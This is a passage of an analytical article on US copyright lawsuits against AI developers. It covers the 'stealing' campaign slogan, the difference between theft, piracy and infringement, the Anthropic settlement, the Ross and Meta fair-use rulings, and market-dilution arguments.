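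Lee assigns each suit to the court where it began. This slightly understates New York's share of the caseload, because six suits against OpenAI had moved there from California and Delaware. Where a case is heard could matter a good deal later, because appeals from San Francisco and Manhattan go to different courts, which don't have to follow each other's rulings.

### Pirate sites and YouTube's lock

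In late 2025 many plaintiffs shifted their complaints from training itself, the main subject of earlier suits, to how AI developers had obtained their copies of the works.

The obvious reason is Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025 the judge in that case found that training on books was fair use, but he left Anthropic exposed to damages for books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and any lawyer could see that the piracy claim had produced the money. Chat GPT Is Eating the World calls suing over pirated downloads the "Shadow Library Strategy", after the usual name for websites that distribute pirated books. It used the label again in spring 2026, when two new suits were filed against Anthropic in one day.

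The argument treats the initial copying of the books as separate from their later use in training. When the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in September 2025, they argued that whatever Apple did with the books afterwards "cannot negate that the initial copying" infringed their rights. If a court accepts this, the authors could win the case even if the court rules against them on training.

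It is uncertain how far the argument extends. Anthropic had downloaded the files itself, but Elizabeth Lyon, who sued Adobe in December 2025, has more steps to prove. She alleges that Adobe trained a small language model on SlimPajama, a dataset derived from RedPajama, which contained pirated books. If so, Adobe may never have visited a pirate site. It would still have made copies, but a jury may well view a company that downloaded a widely used dataset differently from one that got the books from Library Genesis.

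Some plaintiffs wanted better terms. Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money* reported that Carreyrou and the other authors who sued with him had opted out of the Anthropic settlement. The settlement offered about $3,000 a book. The music publishers in the Concord case had asked for permission to add piracy claims to their first suit against Anthropic, and in January 2026 they filed a second. They accuse the company of downloading their compositions from pirate libraries and uploading copies to other users at the same time, which is how BitTorrent normally works. Uploading matters because distribution is a separate right from copying.

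YouTube creators' lawyers base their claim on section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The creators can't argue that their videos were taken from a shadow library, since anyone can watch them for free. YouTube scrambles part of the address of each video file and keeps changing the scrambling, which lawyers call a "rolling cipher". A viewer's browser handles this automatically, but a program that downloads millions of videos has to get around it.

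Two suits against NVIDIA show the change. In August 2024 a YouTube creator named Millette sued the company for infringement, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, and later dropped the case. In November 2025 Ted Entertainment sued NVIDIA over much the same conduct but made only one claim, under section 1201. It later sued ByteDance, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon. Independent musicians have made similar claims against Suno and Udio, accusing them of "stream ripping", or saving songs from YouTube as files.

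Section 1201 probably appeals to plaintiffs because violating it is a separate wrong from copyright infringement. People must register their YouTube videos before suing for infringement, and few do, but that rule does not clearly apply to section 1201 claims. Developers also can't be confident that fair use will excuse a violation.

So far it has little support. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reported that Virginia DeMarchi, a federal magistrate judge in California, refused to dismiss such a claim because the plaintiff had adequately described YouTube's rolling cipher as a measure against unauthorised downloading. That case was about clips in a "reaction video" and did not involve AI, and the ruling settled only that the claim could proceed. A developer can still argue that a measure that lets anyone watch doesn't control access.

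### Signatories who were also plaintiffs

The campaign and the lawsuits have people in common as well as an argument. On launch day the Authors Guild thanked thirteen of its members by name for signing. Twelve of them are among the plaintiffs that Lee's master list names in just two cases.

Eight of the thirteen members had sued OpenAI in Authors Guild v. OpenAI, which began in September 2023: Douglas Preston, Roxana Robinson, Jodi Picoult, George Saunders, Sylvia Day, Jonathan Franzen, Scott Turow and Christina Baker Kline. Four had sued in Bird v. Microsoft: Kai Bird, Daniel Okrent, Hampton Sides and Eloisa James. James is the pen name of Mary Bly, who is a plaintiff in the OpenAI case under her own name. The thirteenth, Stacy Schiff, is in neither list but had joined a related suit by nonfiction writers, now called Alter v. OpenAI.

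These writers signed a text accusing technology companies of theft, which was close to what their lawyers were arguing in court. That isn't improper, and they presumably believe it. But nearly all of them already had a financial stake in the question, which the advertisement didn't mention, so a newspaper reader who took the names as a sample of what novelists think would have been misled.

The members the Guild thanked don't represent the other signatories. The Guild helped to organise the OpenAI suit and is itself a plaintiff, so it was likely to thank its fellow litigants. Andrea Bartz is another litigant, but most of the hundreds of actors, musicians and photographers who signed aren't named plaintiffs in Lee's December list, although some may belong to a class without having taken any action.

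Scarlett Johansson, whose name led most of the coverage, had a dispute with OpenAI that doesn't count as a copyright suit, because she did not sue and copyright doesn't cover the sound of a person's voice. In 2024 her lawyers wrote to the company about a ChatGPT voice called Sky, which sounded like her performance in the film *Her*, and OpenAI paused the voice.

Some organisations were also linked to both the advertisement and the lawsuits. Besides the Authors Guild, the coalition's founders included the RIAA, which represents the big labels that had sued Suno and Udio. The Times, which printed the advertisement, had two suits on Lee's list, one against OpenAI and Microsoft and the other against Perplexity.

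### The count in December 2026

Lee's total was 148 lawsuits on 8 October 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reported more suits later that month, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new ones in November. Adding those eight to Lee's figure gives 156. The total under Lee's rules was probably a little higher by the start of December because of the late-October suits, but the sum is only approximate because Guo and Harfield write for the Copyright Alliance, which counts more narrowly.

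Eight suits in a month is no longer unusual. Lee's list grew by 19 cases in the five months before 5 December 2025, or slightly under four a month, and by 83 over the next ten months, or about eight a month. Some of the increase comes from the broader mix of cases on the list, such as suits against pirate sites, but most of the additions are ordinary complaints against AI developers.

The plaintiffs vary from month to month. YouTubers and other online creators brought most of the new suits in February, and music publishers brought most of those in August (Kim, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*). By early November, US newspapers had sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and supplies search results to chatbots (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). In March 2025, Brave had asked a court to declare that it was not infringing News Corp's copyrights,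 but it then dropped the case, which is one of the three dismissals in the worked example above.

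## Stealing, infringement and piracy

Nearly all the plaintiffs in these suits accuse AI companies of copyright infringement, which they can prove without showing that anyone stole anything. The Human Artistry Campaign made the heavier accusation. Its slogan, together with the text beneath it, amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. AI companies copied creators' work without permission.
2. Anyone who copies a work without permission takes something that belongs to its owner.
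3. Taking what belongs to someone else without permission is theft.
4. Theft is not innovation.

If all four are true, then what the AI companies did is not innovation.

The first premise is largely right, although developers license some of their material and nobody needs permission to copy works in the public domain, such as Jane Austen's novels. Buying a book doesn't give the buyer permission to copy it, because the buyer owns only that copy and the copyright owner keeps the right to make more.

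The second premise is false as a general rule because, under the statute, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". A reviewer who quotes a novel, for example, takes nothing that the novelist owned. The premise might still be true of AI training, but only if training is not fair use, which the coalition assumed.

### Theft and infringement

Theft deprives the owner of the thing taken, but an author whose novel is photocopied still has the manuscript and the copyright, though perhaps fewer sales. Theft and copyright infringement can each happen without the other. Someone who shoplifts a paperback steals from the bookshop but doesn't infringe the copyright. A customer who buys the paperback and posts scans of it online infringes the copyright without stealing anything.

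The Supreme Court distinguished copyright infringement from theft in Dowling v. United States (1985). Paul Dowling helped make and sell bootleg Elvis Presley records, using material such as concert tapes and studio outtakes, and shipped them across the country without paying the owners of the songs. A court convicted him of copyright infringement, which he did not contest on appeal. It also convicted him under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines. Prosecutors argued that the records were stolen goods because the songs on them were unlicensed, whether or not anyone had stolen the tapes.

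The Court threw out the stolen-goods convictions by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun wrote that interference with copyright "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud". He reasoned that an infringer violates a right that the law reserves to the owner, but does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. The owners of Presley's songs could still license them to anyone. The distinction mattered to defendants because a first copyright offence then carried at most a year in prison, while moving stolen goods carried up to ten.

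Dowling interpreted one criminal statute, and it doesn't settle how people may use the word "theft". The three dissenting justices would have called Dowling's conduct theft. In 1997 Congress extended the criminal penalties for infringement in the No Electronic Theft Act. Justice Breyer wrote in a 2005 case about file sharing that deliberate unlawful copying is "no less an unlawful taking of property than garden-variety theft". Prosecutors use the word too. Techdirt's *Federal Prosecutor Claims That Copyright Infringement 'Discourages Smart People'* (2014) criticizes the Justice Department for borrowing it from the entertainment industry in a case where the charges were for infringement.

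Opponents of copyright commonly reply that if copying were stealing, ordinary property law would cover it and nobody would need copyright law. Rick Falkvinge, who founded Sweden's Pirate Party, makes this argument in *Talking Back Lessons* (2013). It is a good point about legal categories, but it doesn't support his further conclusion that copying is not stealing morally. Fraud also has its own statutes, and few people would deny that swindlers steal from their victims.

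### Four ways to get a text

Piracy, in the sense relevant to these lawsuits, means obtaining a copy from an unlawful source. Infringement also depends on what the developer does with the copy. The table applies the ideas of stealing, infringement and piracy to four ways a developer might acquire text for training.

| What the developer did | Theft of a thing? | Piracy? | Infringement? |
|---|---|---|---|
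| Bought a printed book and scanned it | No | No | Not if the scan is fair use, as one judge has ruled |
| Scraped a public web page | No | Usually not | Depends on fair use |
| Downloaded a book from a shadow library | No | Yes | Yes, according to the same judge |
| Licensed a publisher's archive | No | No | No, if the seller had the rights to sell |

The theft column is "no" for all four cases because no owner loses possession of anything. The strict sense of "theft" therefore does not distinguish a company that pays for an archive from one that uses a pirate site.

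Web pages are the hardest case. The source is normally lawful, because the owner put the page online for anyone to read and every reader's browser makes a copy to display it. But a scraper may have bypassed a paywall, or the page may be a pirated copy of a novel. A developer that collects billions of pages will probably collect some pages of both kinds.

Even licensed use can infringe copyright if the seller of the licence does not own the rights. In New York Times v. Tasini (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Times and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by licensing their articles to electronic databases without the writers' consent. The database companies had licences, but the publishers did not own the rights they were licensing.

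### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had both bought and pirated books, so one judge had to rule on both practices in the same case. The plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz, who later signed the advertisement, and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. They sued on 19 August 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025).

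The company wanted a permanent digital library, ideally of every book in the world. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sources, starting with the Books3 collection, followed by about five million files from Library Genesis and about two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it switched to buying printed books, many of them second-hand. It spent millions of dollars on them, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It then used sets of books from the library to train its models.

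Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025, and he treated the copying as three separate uses.

- **Training.** Alsup held that this was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. They did worry about a flood of competing works, and he answered that the same complaint could apply to teaching schoolchildren to write well.
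- **Scanning purchased books.** This was fair use too, for a more modest reason. Anthropic had replaced a paper copy that it owned with a digital one, destroyed the original, and not passed the scan to anyone outside the company.
- **The pirated library.** This was not fair use. Anthropic had paid nothing for these copies, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup therefore regarded building the library as a use of its own, which a later lawful use could not excuse. He left the pirated copies, and the damages for them, to a trial.

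Seven months before the advertisements appeared, Alsup had also described copyright infringement as stealing. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them", and that buying a copy later would not absolve the company of liability "for the theft". He used this language only for the pirate downloads, while the campaign applied it to all unlicensed training, including the kind he had found lawful.

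The ruling also undermines the slogan's fourth premise. Alsup accused the technology's maker of stealing, but in the same decision he called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes." Someone can steal and still innovate, as an engineer would by building a new kind of engine from stolen parts. The coalition's position would have been easier to defend if it had said that innovation does not excuse stealing, which is close to what Alsup held about the library.

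#### The class

In July 2025 Alsup approved a class action, which made the case far more dangerous for Anthropic. The class covered only some of the authors whose books Anthropic had pirated. It excluded Books3, and it included a book from the other two sites only if the book had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered early enough with the U.S. Copyright Office. The seven million files yielded 482,460 eligible works, or about one for every fifteen files. Some of the other files were presumably duplicates.

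Many of the people left out of the settlement protested. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, among those who asked for a wider class or a longer list of works. The court refused, and noted that owners of unlisted books keep their right to sue. This result doesn't fit well with the idea of theft, because the owners of unregistered books get nothing from the settlement, even though Anthropic would have stolen their books as much as the registered ones.

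The potential damages explain why Anthropic settled. A copyright owner can ordinarily claim at least $750 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 works, the total could range from about $362 million to more than $72 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic asked an appeals court to undo the class, saying that Alsup's decision had put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits. The complaint was self-interested but hard to dismiss, because few companies would let a jury choose a number from that range. The two sides signed a preliminary agreement on 25 August, while the appeals court was still considering the request.

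#### The settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work on the list, which is four times the ordinary minimum. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate sites and any copies of them. It did not have to destroy the scans, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*.

In return, the class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about what its models produce, and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement therefore does not license Anthropic to train on these books in future.

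Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror collections went into the training data of any model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover Books3. If it is accurate, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for downloading and keeping book files that it never used to train those models. People often describe the money as payment for training, however. The headline on Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) refers to books "used to train Claude".

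The settlement is an awkward victory for the campaign because, under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have avoided liability for any of these books by buying a used copy for a few dollars and scanning it. The author would have earned nothing from that sale. Developers that learn from the case will probably spend more on used books, and they have no new reason to ask authors for permission.

Class members' objections to the terms, together with other comments, came to 54 filings. Many objectors thought the settlement was too small. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources, or stop training on scanned books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, overruled all the objections and gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She thought the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a very large verdict might not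 have survived an appeal. Only 350 valid requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works, had arrived on time. The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them about $101.6 million, because the fee they requested would have been a windfall for the hours they had worked.

A high take-up is stronger evidence that people wanted the money than that they were satisfied. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors considered the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI developers.

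#### Where the payments stand

No class member filed a timely appeal, according to the *Status Report* (2026) that Class Counsel, the authors' lawyers, sent to the court on 2 September. Two groups of lawyers appealed, but only over their exclusion from the fees, so their appeals could not delay the settlement. By the time of the report, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion plus interest, and owners had claimed 449,731 works, or 93% of the list. After fees and costs, about $991 million was ready to distribute, or $2,203.56 per claimed work.

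The lawyers had promised the money by 15 November, but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later moved the date to the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that payments began to arrive that week. Payments for works whose owners disagree about how to divide the money must wait for a later round. Self-published authors keep the whole sum, but for conventionally published trade books, the default is an even split between author and publisher.

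Anthropic's last $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of certain fundraising events if one came sooner. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market flotation in November was such an event, which moved the deadline to December 2026. After lawyers' fees, the money should add about $930 per work, bringing the total to slightly over $3,100 per work. The total is higher than the original estimate mainly because owners who filed claims will share the money for unclaimed works.

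### The campaign's critics and the reply

Stephan Kinsella, the patent lawyer and libertarian writer behind the C4SIF blog, rejects the slogan's second premise, replying that "copying is not theft". He argues that people need property rules for things like fields, which two farmers cannot plough in different ways at once, but not for stories, which any number of people can use at the same time. In his view, copyright gives a novelist a veto over what strangers do with their own paper and printers. He compares this to a servitude, a right over somebody else's property, such as a neighbour's right to limit the height of a building. Landowners normally agree to a servitude, but the strangers have not agreed to the novelist's veto. He concludes that because all innovation builds on earlier work, copyright and patents obstruct it and perversely turn it into a kind of theft.

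Kinsella's position is consistent and has the advantage of not depending on how courts interpret fair use. But it also implies that Library Genesis does nothing wrong, and neither does a printer who sells a living novelist's new book without paying her. AI companies have not generally argued for this in court, where they rely on an exception within copyright law. Because Kinsella argues for abolishing that law, his argument is little help in deciding whether a company has broken it.

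Hogg and Garcia accept copyright but object to using one word for several different acts. They cite the Anthropic ruling as an example of the care they want, because Alsup separated how the company got its books from what it did with them. They compare this to the difference between "how you got a book" and "did you learn something from it". The comparison slightly favors the developers, since a person can learn from a book without copying it and a model cannot. The distinction still holds, because getting a book and using it are separate acts whether or not a machine learns as a person does.

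They worry more about legislation. If Congress treats training as theft, they argue, companies with huge catalogues will sell licences to the wealthiest developers, and small publishers, start-ups, researchers and working artists will lose out. They would rather act against outputs that infringe, make developers disclose more, and allow several forms of payment without turning "the entire internet into a toll road". As evidence that strong enforcement can hurt creative people, they cite the case of Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. A record label had one of his lectures taken down because it included short clips of a song by the band Phoenix.

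The reply in IPWatchdog is much angrier. It calls the critics' two organisations "tech-aligned proxies" for the AI industry, without evidence that they were speaking for anyone else, and dismisses their examples as old and "cherrypicked". Its best argument is about small creators. If training requires no licence, an independent illustrator can neither charge for the use of her work nor refuse it. Her bargaining position may be weak under a licensing system, but it would be weaker without one. Hogg and Garcia have no full answer to this. They could say that a right worth a few dollars a year doesn't make up for a market that shuts out new developers, but they would need figures to support that, and neither side gave any.

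The piece does not discuss the Anthropic ruling or the legal difference between infringement and theft. It describes the slogan as "simple and obvious" and says that people correctly understood it as support for the principle that willing buyers and sellers should license training. On that reading, the theft is training without a licence, which Alsup had found lawful. The campaign's defenders therefore need to say either that he was wrong or that they were not talking about the law.

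The second option is more promising. People say that a comedian stole a joke or that a colleague stole an idea without alleging a crime. They mean that someone unfairly took the benefit of another person's work without credit or payment. On this reading, Dowling is irrelevant, because the signatories were making a moral complaint in ordinary English. That complaint would stand even if every court ruled for the developers, and even though signatories such as Bonnie Raitt still have their songs.

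The coalition can't rely wholly on this defence, because it also accused the companies of breaking the law. Its moral complaint also needs an argument for why training is different from the other ways people benefit from each other's work without paying for it. A young guitarist might copy Raitt's slide technique from her records, for example, and most people would call that a compliment. The coalition could point to the scale of the copying, the companies' size, or the risk that the product will compete with the people whose work went into it. Each is a reasonable ground for complaint, but none of them appears in the advertisement's text.

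The moral charge of stealing is easiest to accept when a wealthy company took books from a shadow library for nothing, although they were for sale. It is harder to make against a company that bought a book at the asking price. The complaint in that case is that the price of one copy is too little for what the company then did with it, which is a dispute about fair payment that the word "stealing" describes poorly.

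## Fair use: what the courts have decided about training

The slogan's legal merit depends on whether training is fair use. Courts decide this case by case, so the campaign's accusation could be right about some companies but not others.

When the advertisements appeared on 22 January 2026, US courts had ruled on fair use in training only three times. A judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, a small legal research company, in February 2025. Two judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta that June, two days apart, although Anthropic's win did not cover its pirated library. All three were trial court rulings, which other judges need not follow. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported seven decisions in February 2026, but that total included courts abroad, which do not apply American fair use.

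### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. Nobody owns the text of court opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of individual points of law. Each headnote is usually no longer than 800 characters and links to the passage it came from.

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to let lawyers ask a question in ordinary language and get back the relevant passages from judicial opinions. The company had about ten million opinions to search, but it also needed sample questions with good and bad answers to teach its program the difference. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

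Ross then paid another company, LegalEase Solutions, for about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into numerical data and trained its program on them. Ross's customers saw only passages from opinions, never headnotes.

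Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH and West Publishing Corp. v. Ross Intelligence*, compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the court opinions. If a question was worded much more like the headnote than like the opinion, he took that as evidence of copying. For 2,243 headnotes, he thought the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. The real texts are under seal, so he made up an example in which the headnote defines originality as independent creation with "some minimal degree of creativity", and the memo asks, in almost the same words, whether originality means that.

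In 2023 Bibas decided to leave most of the case, including fair use, to a jury. He changed his mind after studying the material more closely before the trial, and himself ruled for Thomson Reuters.

The first factor, the purpose of the use, was the difficult one. Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only at an intermediate step, and that its final product did not contain them. Courts had allowed this kind of copying with software. For example, a company could copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Bibas replied that those cases involved computer code, and that copying it was the only way to get at the ideas in it. He held that Ross's use was not transformative, because Ross did not need the headnotes to write legal questions and used them to make it easier to build a competing research tool.

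He decided the second and third factors in Ross's favor, because writing a headnote takes judgment but much less creativity than writing a novel, and because Ross had not shown any headnotes to the public. He decided the fourth factor, which he considered the most important, for Thomson Reuters. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could also harm a potential market for headnotes as training data for legal AI. He added that "only non-generative AI" was before him, because Ross's program found existing text and wrote nothing new.

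The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found that Bibas gave little explanation of why Ross should lose when other intermediate copiers had won. Courts had also excused companies and libraries that copied student essays to detect plagiarism, or scanned whole books to make them searchable. Those works were ordinary writing, so the earlier cases can't all be distinguished as cases about code. In Sag's reading, Bibas came closest to an explanation when he said that Ross's product answered legal questions with judicial opinions, much as Westlaw does. The distinction is reasonable, but Bibas needed to argue for it more fully.

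### The Ross appeal

The case went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. At oral argument in June 2026, Ross's lawyer began by saying that ASTM v. UpCodes, which the same court had decided two months earlier, required the judges to rule for Ross, according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026).

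UpCodes runs a free website of building codes, where it posts technical standards that ASTM, a private body, wrote and governments later adopted as law. Reed Smith's *When standards become law fair use kicks in* explains that ASTM asked for an order to take the standards down, and that the trial judge refused because UpCodes would probably win on fair use. The Third Circuit agreed on 7 April 2026. The case did not involve training, but it gave Ross a recent example of a court letting a company continue to copy private work to help people find the law.

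On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling against Ross. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for all three judges that despite Ross's talk of the future of legal AI, this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". UpCodes is probably different because its readers need the exact words of a standard once those words are law, whereas Ross's customers needed only the opinions, which were already free.

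On the first factor, the court conceded that training a program was "arguably" a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers. But it looked at Ross's purpose, which was to build a product that helps people find relevant law, as Westlaw's headnotes do. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges considered this "minimally transformative at best".

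The opinion also addresses the comparison that Sag had found inadequate. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court distinguished Google's scanning of library books because Google had built a search tool, which served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. Ross hoped its customers would stop using Westlaw. On the software cases, the court held that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Using the headnotes was quicker, but Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had.

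The second factor again slightly favoured Ross, but this time the third went against it. Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That percentage matches the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters had accused it of copying, while the 2,243 in Bibas's ruling make up 0.008%. Neither percentage helped Ross, because the judges regarded each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had needed none of them. On the fourth factor, they found that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. Some law firms had switched to Ross before it closed its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

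Ross's staff had also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the rules, and one employee had posed as a lawyer in solo practice. The court said this conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. Bibas had thought it would not change the result, and he was probably right.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in San Francisco and Manhattan, who are hearing most of the AI suits, may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

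Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that favours wider access to writing, objects mainly to the decision on originality, and specifically to its treatment of "merger", the rule that nobody can own a form of words if there are hardly any other ways to express the same idea. Bibas had answered that a point of law can be put in many ways. That is true of a complicated holding, but harder to believe of the one-line definition in his own example. On the other side, Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, wrote for the Copyright Alliance that the makers of chatbots and image generators should be concerned. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected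 others to test its reasoning almost immediately.

If other courts adopt the method, they will compare what the finished product does for its users with what the copied work does for its readers, and the results would vary widely. A novelist would struggle on the first factor, because people do not read a novel for the same reason they ask a chatbot to tidy up an email. A songwriter suing a company whose product makes songs would have a much better argument. A newspaper might fall in between, since some people ask a chatbot what happened in the Senate yesterday and others ask it to plan a holiday.

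The ruling also matters for the fourth factor. Ross's product did not reproduce any headnotes, and its answers came from public documents and infringed nothing. The judges still counted the customers it took from Westlaw as harm. That is a problem for developers who argue that a model does no relevant harm as long as its output doesn't copy anyone's work.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen writers, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama language models. Meta's staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but found that publishers often could not license books for AI training because the authors had kept that right. Meta gave up on licensing and downloaded books from shadow libraries, including Library Genesis.

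Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He thought the first factor clearly favoured the company. He called Meta's use of the writers' books "highly transformative" because people read them for pleasure or instruction, while Llama's users ask it to translate, write code or draft a letter. The use was also very commercial, since Meta expected its generative AI to earn at least $460 billion over ten years, but he did not think this outweighed the difference in purpose.

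The writers argued that Meta's fair use defence should fail because it had downloaded pirated copies. Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training they were for, so the training's good purpose covered them too. Two days earlier, Alsup had judged Anthropic's pirated library separately from its training. In a brief in the OpenAI litigation, Copyright Alliance (2026) took a view closer to Alsup's, arguing that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

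Chhabria found that the second factor favored the writers, because their books were highly creative, and that the third favored Meta. The company had copied entire books, but he considered that amount reasonable for the purpose because a model learns more from a whole book than from part of one.

The outcome then depended on harm to the market. The writers first argued that Llama could repeat passages from their books, but even prompts designed to extract memorised text had produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. They also argued that they had lost the licence fees Meta would have paid. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because a copyright owner can claim a lost fee for any use, including a fair one.

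Chhabria thought a third argument could have won, which was that Llama might help people produce so many competing books that sales of the originals would fall. But the writers had barely raised it and offered no real evidence for it, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales. Since this was summary judgment, Chhabria had to decide on the evidence he had, and he ruled for Meta.

In Chhabria's view, training on copyrighted work without permission will be illegal "in most cases", and these writers had "made the wrong arguments". The case was not a class action, so only the thirteen plaintiffs lost. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, since companies expecting to make so much money from it could find a way to pay for the work they needed. That reasoning supports the coalition's case for licensing, although Meta won. His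 remarks about other cases were not necessary to the result and are not binding.

The table shows whom each factor favoured. The Bartz column covers only Anthropic's training and leaves out its library.

| Factor | Ross, trial court | Ross, appeal | Bartz, training | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| 2. Nature of the work | Developer | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner |
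| 3. Amount | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| 4. Market | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Fair use? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The party that won the first and fourth factors won every time. The second factor favored the losing party in all four columns, so whether the work is a creative novel or a legal summary has mattered little so far.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that the Anthropic and Meta rulings each depended on the evidence in that case. This is clearest in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge might well have ruled the other way if the writers had presented evidence from an economist.

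### Market dilution

The argument that Chhabria thought could have won is usually called market dilution. In full, it has four premises:

1. A generative model can produce large numbers of works of the same kind as those it trained on, quickly and at little cost.
2. Some people will buy or read these works in place of the originals.
3. The model can do this, or can do it as well as it does, because the developer trained it on copyrighted work without permission.
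4. Sales lost in this way count as harm under the fourth factor, even if none of the new works copies any of the old ones.

If all four are true, the fourth factor weighs against the developer.

Alsup rejected the fourth premise by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Some of those children will grow up to compete with the authors whose books they read at school, and nobody thinks this infringes copyright. He wrote that the Copyright Act aims to encourage original works, "not to protect authors against competition".

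Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy, because a model lets one person produce an enormous number of books in very little time, while a school slowly produces a few writers who still have to write each book themselves. He accused Alsup of brushing aside the most important of the four factors. Readers would still want Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, a biography of Lyndon Johnson, he argued, but a flood of machine-written biographies could badly hurt lesser-known books about Johnson. Fewer people would then write such books, and copyright exists to prevent that.

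Both judges have a point, but on different questions. Alsup is right that a rival who writes a better biography does an author no legal wrong. But the fourth factor comes up only when someone has copied the author's work and claims fair use. It covers the effect "upon the potential market for or value of" that work, and that wording does not limit the effect to sales lost to copies. The U.S. Copyright Office took the same view in its 2025 report on AI training, although it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The schoolchildren comparison also leaves out the copying, because a child who reads a book does not copy it.

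The Ross appeal gives some support to Chhabria's dilution theory, because the court counted competition from a product whose output did not infringe. But Ross was one company trying to replace one product, and the lost customers were easy to identify. In a dilution case, thousands of people use a general-purpose model to make books, and no single book does much damage.

#### What a plaintiff would have to prove

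Chhabria's ruling shows that it isn't enough to claim that AI-generated works will flood the market. In a hypothetical case, a romance novelist sells 10,000 copies a year, and her sales fall to 8,000 after AI-written romances go on sale. Those facts could support many different conclusions about market harm.

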